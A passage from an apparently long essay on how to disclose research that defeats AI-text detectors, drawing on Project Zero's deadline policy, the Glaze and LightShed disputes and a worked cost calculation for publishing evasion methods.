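But the success of adversarial training carries over only partly to text. A defence that does well against the strongest attack within a fixed limit has passed a demanding test, whereas a text detector that does well against ten humanizers may next face one unlike any of them. Kang and colleagues' results suggest some benefit against new attacks, perhaps a substantial one, but their 43% figure is for particular kinds of image distortion and shouldn't be used to predict results for humanizers.

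Malware detection is a better model for the ordinary case, in which most people use a few popular tools. If new humanizers, like much new malware, are mostly variations on old ones, then training on published samples should catch many of their users. This is plausible because several humanizers that Masrour and colleagues examined were just prompted language models. But text detection lacks a shared supply of attacks. VirusTotal collects new malware worldwide every day, while Pangram and GPTZero each have to assemble their own samples.

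### When defence material reaches attackers

Image researchers generally assume that the attacker knows how a defence works. Athalye and colleagues argue that in any realistic test, the attacker should at least know the defence's design and training method and be able to submit inputs to it. Carlini and Wagner's experiment with split training data supports this, since an attacker with a similar dataset could succeed without access to the original detector.

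StealthRL's failure against GPTZero and Pangram suggests that secrecy protects commercial text detectors more than it protects image-recognition defenses. Carlini and Wagner's attacker had data of the same size and quality as the defender's, but an evader doesn't have a training set like Pangram's 28 million human documents. Ren and colleagues showed with their agent that this protection disappears once an evader can submit texts freely. The detector is then at the same disadvantage as in image recognition, because it moves first.

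Uploading a file to VirusTotal gives defenders a sample, and checking an essay with an AI detector can also give the company a sample if it keeps the text. Repeated checks of slightly different versions would suggest that someone was trying to evade detection, but an honest student worried about a false accusation might do the same, so the company still wouldn't know how to label the text.

Late detection is also less useful for text than for malware. An antivirus product that can recognize a file only after a month can still protect computers the file hasn't reached and find copies on those it has. An essay only has to evade detection once, when it is graded. A school could recheck old essays, but it would have to decide whether to reopen a grade because of a detector score that didn't exist when the student submitted the work.

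## Software flaw disclosure, the Glaze dispute and what carries over to detectors

Many people who look for software flaws warn the developers before publishing, as Tramèr and colleagues did with image defences. Some follow written rules. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to whoever can fix it, then publishes the details once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes.

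### How Google Project Zero discloses a flaw

Project Zero is a Google team that searches for security flaws in widely used software and hardware, including Google's own products. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, disclosure normally works like this:

1. The team sends a detailed technical report to the vendor, or to the people who run an open-source project.
2. The vendor has 90 days to release a fix.
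3. If it meets the deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix, then publishes the details. A flaw fixed on day 47 becomes public on day 77.
4. If the vendor misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes on day 90.

A vendor that expects to finish a fix up to 14 days late can ask for an extension, and the details then come out by day 120. If someone is already using the flaw against real people, the vendor has 7 days instead of 90.

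In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of early announcements. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team names the vendor, the product and the date when the deadline expires, but gives no technical details. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, wrote that a chipmaker may have a fix ready long before phone makers build it into their products. Phone makers know to expect a fix when they see the early announcement.

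Google Project Zero (2019) justifies the deadline by what happened during the decade or more when Google's researchers let vendors decide when the details would come out. Many fixes took more than six months, and vendors never fixed some of the flaws. By July 2025, vendors had met the deadline for 95.5% of 2,131 flaws. Without a comparison group, this doesn't show how many they would have fixed in time anyway, though one vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years.

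The team also worries about flaws that attackers have already found for themselves. A slow fix does little harm if only the vendor and the researcher know about a flaw, but if attackers know too, each extra week of delay leaves unwarned users exposed.

Even with a deadline, some flaws take much longer to fix than others. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* tracker listed fix times ranging from under a day to 101 days for that year's reports. Six reports were past their deadline, five of them about Google's own Android and Pixel products. For 46 of the 57 closed reports, the team didn't know when the fix had first reached a user's device.

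### How well detectors fit these rules

Coordinated disclosure works best when a known maintainer can fix a specific flaw completely and users install the fix. AI detectors meet these conditions only in part.

The makers of commercial detectors are known, but there are many of them. A weakness that GPTZero and Pangram share, such as failing to flag text from base models, may well affect their competitors too. A researcher who tells only the two best-known companies leaves schools that use other products unprotected, but every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Project Zero refuses by default to share its reports with third parties because it has seen sharing lead to more leaks and slower fixes. Some recipients may also have conflicting interests. For example, Superhuman, which has agreed to buy GPTZero, offers its own humanizer.

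Research detectors may have nobody left to maintain them. *Why I attack* (Carlini, 2024) describes a similar case. As a student at Berkeley, Carlini found a flaw in the university's enrolment system that could have let him change other students' enrolment, but everyone who had built the system had left. He kept quiet for four years because students couldn't stop using the system and a warning would mainly have helped attackers. A school can stop using a detector, so a researcher who finds a serious weakness in an abandoned one has more reason to publish than Carlini did.

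Flaws are also harder to define in detectors than in other software. A programmer can usually reproduce a software flaw, for instance by opening the file that crashes the program. A detector's weakness is its miss rate, the share of AI text it fails to flag, and every detector misses some. If a researcher reports that a detector missed 40 of 100 AI-written essays, the vendor may reply that it accepted that miss rate to avoid accusing honest students.

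Pangram's position that base-model text is outside its detector's scope resembles a software vendor's refusal to fix a reported bug. When a vendor refuses, Project Zero publishes the details without waiting for the deadline. It reasons that if the vendor doesn't consider the problem a security flaw, the details don't need to be kept secret.

A good software patch closes the reported hole, but retraining a detector usually only lowers its miss rate. A new version of the same attack may still work, as Meng and colleagues found with GradEscape. Retraining can also harm honest writers by causing the detector to wrongly flag more of their work as AI-generated.

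Fixes are easier to install for detectors than for most software. GPTZero and Pangram can update the detectors on their own servers, so customers get the new version automatically, and the 30-day wait in Project Zero's policy would be largely unnecessary. Pangram's update after GPT-5.4 took roughly eight to ten weeks, which would also have met a 90-day deadline. But someone who has downloaded a public detector still has to replace it.

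Publishing after a fix is also riskier for detectors than for software. Google Project Zero argues that its reports give attackers little help, because each one usually covers a single step of an attack and the rest takes a lot of skilled work. Most people who could do that work could also find flaws themselves. A student needs no such skill to use a released humanizer. Humanizer makers can also read the paper, learn which weakness the detector maker has just trained against, and look for a variation that still works.

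### Arguments for secrecy and openness

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system except the key, which users can easily change. This became known as Kerckhoffs's principle, and it is the usual argument against relying on a secret design.

An AI detector has nothing quite like a key. Its weights may be secret, but replacing them means retraining the detector. Each verdict also reveals a little about how the detector works, whereas a wrong guess at a good cipher's key reveals almost nothing about the right one. Watermarking is closer to Kerckhoffs's principle, since a company can publish the method and keep only the pattern secret. But an evader can destroy a watermark by paraphrasing the text, without learning the pattern.

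In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire tried to explain why open-source programmers favour openness while armies favour secrecy. Disclosure can help attackers, defenders or both. Open-source programmers expect attackers to learn little from it and defenders to learn a lot, while armies usually expect the opposite.

In Swire's model, hiding a defence, such as a pit, works best against a first attack. Secrecy helps less as attackers make more attempts, learn from each one and share what they learn. It helps more if defenders can change the defence between attacks.

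A company that makes a humanizer can test thousands of texts against a detector it has paid to use, then sell the resulting tool to all its customers. Keeping the detector's design secret won't stop such a company for long. Secrecy is more useful against a student with one essay and no access to Turnitin, who is more like an intruder attacking a system for the first time.

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe applied similar reasoning to AI research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They argue that whether publication reduces misuse depends on whether attackers and defenders would have obtained the knowledge anyway and how well each can use it. It also depends on whether defenders have the resources to look for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to deploy everywhere. They warn AI researchers against simply adopting the norms of software security,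 where defenders can often issue a patch.

On this account, the base-model weakness is a hard case because detector makers have the skill to use the research and can update their products quickly, but nobody has yet demonstrated a fix with an acceptable false positive rate. Xu and colleagues also defended their release partly by arguing that the risk already existed, a claim about what evaders would have known anyway.

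Detector makers can reply that fraud prevention has never met Kerckhoffs's standard. Banks don't publish the spending patterns that make them block a card, and when criminals eventually work some of them out, the banks change their rules. Leibowicz and colleagues used the history of fraud prevention to defend restricted access to deepfake detectors. Temporary secrecy is worthwhile if the defender can replace a rule about as fast as attackers can learn it.

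Text detectors that anyone can pay to use probably don't meet that condition, because evaders can practise on them, as Ren and colleagues' agent did on Pangram, and an update can take weeks. Their mistakes are also harder to correct than a bank's. A bank can phone a customer and unblock a card within minutes, but a wrongly accused student may face a hearing and have no way to examine a secret detector.

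### The Glaze dispute

In 2024, researchers argued publicly over how to disclose a weakness in Glaze, a free program from the University of Chicago that artists use to stop others from training image generators to imitate their work. Glaze makes small changes to a digital artwork so that it looks the same to people but looks like a different style to an AI model. For example, a realistic charcoal portrait might look like an abstract painting to the model.

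Glaze came out in March 2023, and artists had downloaded it more than 740,000 times by that June. The original paper, *Glaze* (2023), said that the program was not a permanent solution, that future attacks might defeat it, and that imitators could still learn an artist's style from older, unprotected work. The Glaze team made the program free but kept its code private "to raise the bar for adaptive attacks".

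In June 2024, Hönig, Rando and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that ordinary image tools, such as software for enlarging pictures, could remove the protection that Glaze and similar programs add to artwork. They worked without Glaze's code, which its developers had not shared with them. They sent the Glaze team a draft before publication and later released their own code and images.

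The Glaze team thanked the attackers for disclosing the attack responsibly. Using the draft, the team built its own version of the attack, confirmed that it greatly weakened the first version of Glaze and had some effect on the second, and prepared an update, Glaze 2.1. The attackers then shared their code, which produced better images than the team's version had, so the team's first tests had used a weaker attack than the real one. A detector maker who receives only a description of an attack could likewise test an update against a weaker copy and wrongly conclude that the update works.

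The team said Glaze 2.1 gave stronger protection than earlier versions. It also argued that the attack often spoils a picture, because removing Glaze's changes also replaces some of the artist's own detail. The damage is greatest in faces and textured art. Smooth, flat-coloured styles such as cartoons remained more vulnerable.

The argument became personal when Ben Zhao, the professor who leads the Glaze project, criticized Nicholas Carlini, one of the four attackers, on a chat server with 15,000 members. Carlini replied in a blog post on 24 June that his team had sent Zhao's group the draft to check for errors, and that waiting for a patch made no sense in this case.

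Carlini decides how long to wait before disclosing a flaw by asking how much a fix would help. When he found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, he gave OpenAI 90 days because the company could change its own service. When an encryption method is broken, a new method can't protect files that have already been downloaded. He treats Glaze like broken encryption, because an imitator can save protected pictures and use an attack on them once one appears. Each day of delay would have led more artists to post work under protection that was about to fail.

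The Glaze team understood the attackers to be arguing mainly that imperfect protection is worse than none. The team disagreed and compared Glaze to antivirus programs and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes beat them. It expected artists to update Glaze and treat their pictures again after each new attack.

Which side is right depends partly on what artists would have done without Glaze. An artist who would have posted the pictures anyway loses little by using an imperfect tool and may deter some imitators, but one who posts only because of Glaze is worse off if the protection fails. Neither Carlini's post nor the team's reply gives figures on how many artists are in each position.

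Carlini's argument also supports publishing a warning more strongly than publishing code, since artists needed to know that the protection could fail but didn't need a program that removes it. Withholding the code would have made little difference here, because the attack relied on tools that were already easy to get. A method like HIP requires a specially trained model, so releasing that model provides much more than the warning alone.

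### Old pictures and old essays

Artists could use Glaze 2.1 to protect new pictures and to replace the old ones on their own pages, but it could not protect copies that imitators had already saved.

With AI detectors, the defender usually keeps a copy of the text. A school that stores submitted essays can run a better detector on them next year, and students can't humanize their essays again after submitting them. Saving copies and waiting for better technology therefore helps the school, whereas with Glaze it helps the imitator.

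Later checks are most useful for text that people continue to read, such as a scientific publisher's articles or a shopping site's reviews. The prospect of later checks might also deter some people from using a humanizer that works only against today's detectors. For that, the school or publisher would have to keep the texts and say in advance how it will treat new results.

Rescanning old essays also produces false accusations. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, an archive of 200,000 human-written essays would yield about 200 false flags, many of them against people who have graduated and no longer have their drafts. Rescanning with each new version of the detector would add more, unless every version made the same mistakes. A school could instead use the old essays only to estimate how much humanized text it had missed, without reopening individual cases.

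### LightShed and the limits of private code

A year later, *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) showed that others can learn how a protection tool alters its input even if its code is private. Anyone can run pictures through Glaze and a related program, NightShade, and collect as many before-and-after pairs as they need. Foerster and colleagues trained a model on examples made with such tools, and it learned to recognize and remove the hidden changes.

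The model recognized 99.98% of pictures protected with NightShade and flagged none of the unprotected ones. NightShade is meant to corrupt a model's training by making it associate pictures with the wrong concepts. An image-generator company could avoid this by using such a detector to discard the protected pictures. LightShed goes further and restores them to close to their original form. Foerster and colleagues also report that a single model can recognize the changes made by different protection programs.

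Here, material from a defence reached an attacker's training data. Pangram did much the same to humanizer makers when it bought subscriptions to their tools. In both cases, the people who alter the content have to distribute a working tool, and anyone who uses it can make labelled examples. Keeping its code private therefore gives a humanizer company limited protection. It can protect itself better by capping how much text each customer may process or by changing its product often.

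Unlike Hönig and colleagues, the LightShed team restricted access to its code. The project page requires researchers to email a request form and limits the code to research use. The team still publicized the result. In a University of Cambridge statement, Foerster said that artists needed to know they were still at risk and that the team hoped to work with others on better protection.

Restricting access to one program has a limited effect if people can get similar results another way. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) presents an attack that uses general image models and doesn't need the paired training examples that LightShed uses. Someone who is refused access to LightShed could try this attack instead.

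### Ways to release evasion research

Researchers who find a way past AI detectors have several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| Option | What detector makers gain | What evaders don't get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to vendors | Time to retrain before publication | A period when the method is public and no vendor is ready | Vendors left off the list gain nothing, and any recipient may leak |
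| Delayed code | An early description, and later the means to test against the exact method | A ready-made tool during the delay | Skilled evaders can rebuild the method from the description |
| Samples without the generator | Text to train on immediately | A tool for disguising their own text | The samples cover only one version of the method |
| Vetted access | Code that can produce fresh samples | Anonymous access to that code | Someone has to judge applicants, and approved users may share it |
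| Withheld test set | An independent measure of performance on unseen attacks | Texts to learn from | Detector makers have nothing to train on |

Researchers can combine these options. They might give vendors the code privately, publish the finding after the vendors have retrained, and keep some of the attacked texts for later tests. Sending the code with the notice would also avoid the problem the Glaze team had with its weaker copy of the attack.

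A dataset of humanized text is safer to publish without the AI-written originals, which humanizer makers need more than detector makers do. Some risk remains, since someone could ask a language model to write an approximate original for each text.

Vetting needs clear rules about who qualifies. If access is for research only, as with LightShed, a company that wants to improve a commercial detector may not be eligible, though its customers would benefit most. If any detector company qualifies, one that also sells a humanizer could apply. The researchers could require that company to keep the material from its humanizer team, but would have trouble checking that it did.

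Withheld tests can also lose their value. To test a commercial detector, researchers normally have to submit the texts to the vendor's servers, where the vendor could save and train on them. Researchers could reduce this risk by using a different part of the collection each time, or by getting the vendor to agree not to keep the texts. Each batch would also need a few human texts, both to measure false positives and to stop the vendor from assuming that the whole batch is AI-made.

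Researchers could also announce flaws early, as Project Zero does. A notice might say that two detectors miss a certain kind of humanized text and give a publication date, without describing the method. Computer users can do little about a software flaw until a patch arrives, but schools could respond at once by putting less trust in essays that pass and keeping copies to recheck later. Evaders would also learn from the notice that some method works, but they would still have to find it.

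Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed a broader reporting system for general-purpose AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Researchers would use standard flaw reports and follow agreed rules of conduct. AI companies would accept reports about many kinds of flaw and promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. A shared coordination service would send each report to every company the flaw might affect, since a flaw in one AI system often exists in others.

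Their proposals, though written for a different kind of product, would suit detectors. A standard report could include the detector's version, the test date, the number and kind of texts, and the detection and false positive rates at the same threshold. A coordinator could send the report to all affected vendors, so that each researcher wouldn't have to draw up a list. The coordinator would also have to decide whether to give the full details to companies that sell both detectors and humanizers.

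The same system could handle false accusations. If a detector tends to flag essays by people writing in a second language, schools need to know immediately, and publishing the problem doesn't give evaders a tool. A long private notice period would only allow more false accusations, so researchers should treat such a finding differently from a new evasion method.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that some students already use an evasion method privately, and a research team is deciding whether to publish it. The aim is to minimize the number of humanized essays that detectors miss over the next year. Let

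- *H* be the length of the period, 52 weeks;
- *D* be the number of weeks that detector makers need to retrain;
- *u* be the number of essays a week that already use the method;
- *v* be the number of additional essays a week that use it after publication, counting only those that detectors would otherwise have caught or students would have written themselves;
- *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the shares that detectors miss before and after retraining, here 90% and 30%.

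If the team keeps quiet and detector makers never discover the method, they miss *uHm*₀ essays. If the team publishes immediately, they miss

(*u* + *v*) [*Dm*₀ + (*H* − *D*)*m*₁]

If the team gives private notice and publishes only when the retrained detectors are ready, they miss

*uDm*₀ + (*u* + *v*)(*H* − *D*)*m*₁

| Weeks to retrain | Existing use per week | Added use per week | Missed if the team keeps quiet | Missed if it publishes immediately | Missed if it gives notice, then publishes |
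|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 46,800 | 33,600 | 31,800 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 46,800 | 43,200 | 34,200 |
| 26 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 46,800 | 62,400 | 39,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 4,680 | 23,760 | 14,760 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 46,800 | 86,400 | 59,400 |

If 1,000 essays a week already use the method and publication adds another 1,000, immediate publication helps if retraining takes ten weeks but does harm if it takes 26. Private notice makes publication worthwhile even in the slower case. But when few people already use the method, or publication attracts many more, notice only reduces the harm, because the retrained detectors still miss 30% of a much larger number of essays.

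For immediate publication to help, the ratio of added to existing use has to satisfy

*v*/*u* < *Hm*₀ / [*Dm*₀ + (*H* − *D*)*m*₁] − 1

With ten weeks of retraining, the limit is about 1.17, so publication helps only if it adds fewer than 117 users for every 100 who already had the method. If humanizer makers adapt and the miss rate after retraining is 60% instead of 30%, the limit falls to about 0.37.

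Detector makers might also discover the method on their own. Suppose they would have found it after 20 weeks and finished retraining ten weeks later. Keeping quiet would then lead to 33,600 missed essays in the scenario in the table's second row, slightly fewer than giving notice and publishing. A team that believes the method is already in wide use should therefore also consider whether detector makers are likely to have samples of its output.

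Telling vendors privately and never publishing would do even better on this measure if the vendors act, with 21,600 missed essays in the second row. If they ignore the report, the number returns to 46,800. Assuming that the prospect of publication would make vendors retrain on time, notice followed by publication is better if they are less than 50% likely to act on a purely private report. Project Zero's experience before it adopted deadlines is a reason not to assume that they are likely to act.

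These totals leave out honest writers who are wrongly flagged. If detectors check 100,000 human essays a week and retraining raises their false positive rate by 0.1 percentage points, they would wrongly flag 4,200 more essays over the 42 weeks after the update. In the second row, notice followed by publication reduces missed essays by 12,600 compared with keeping quiet, or three for each additional false flag. A school that considers one false accusation worse than three missed essays would be better off without the update.
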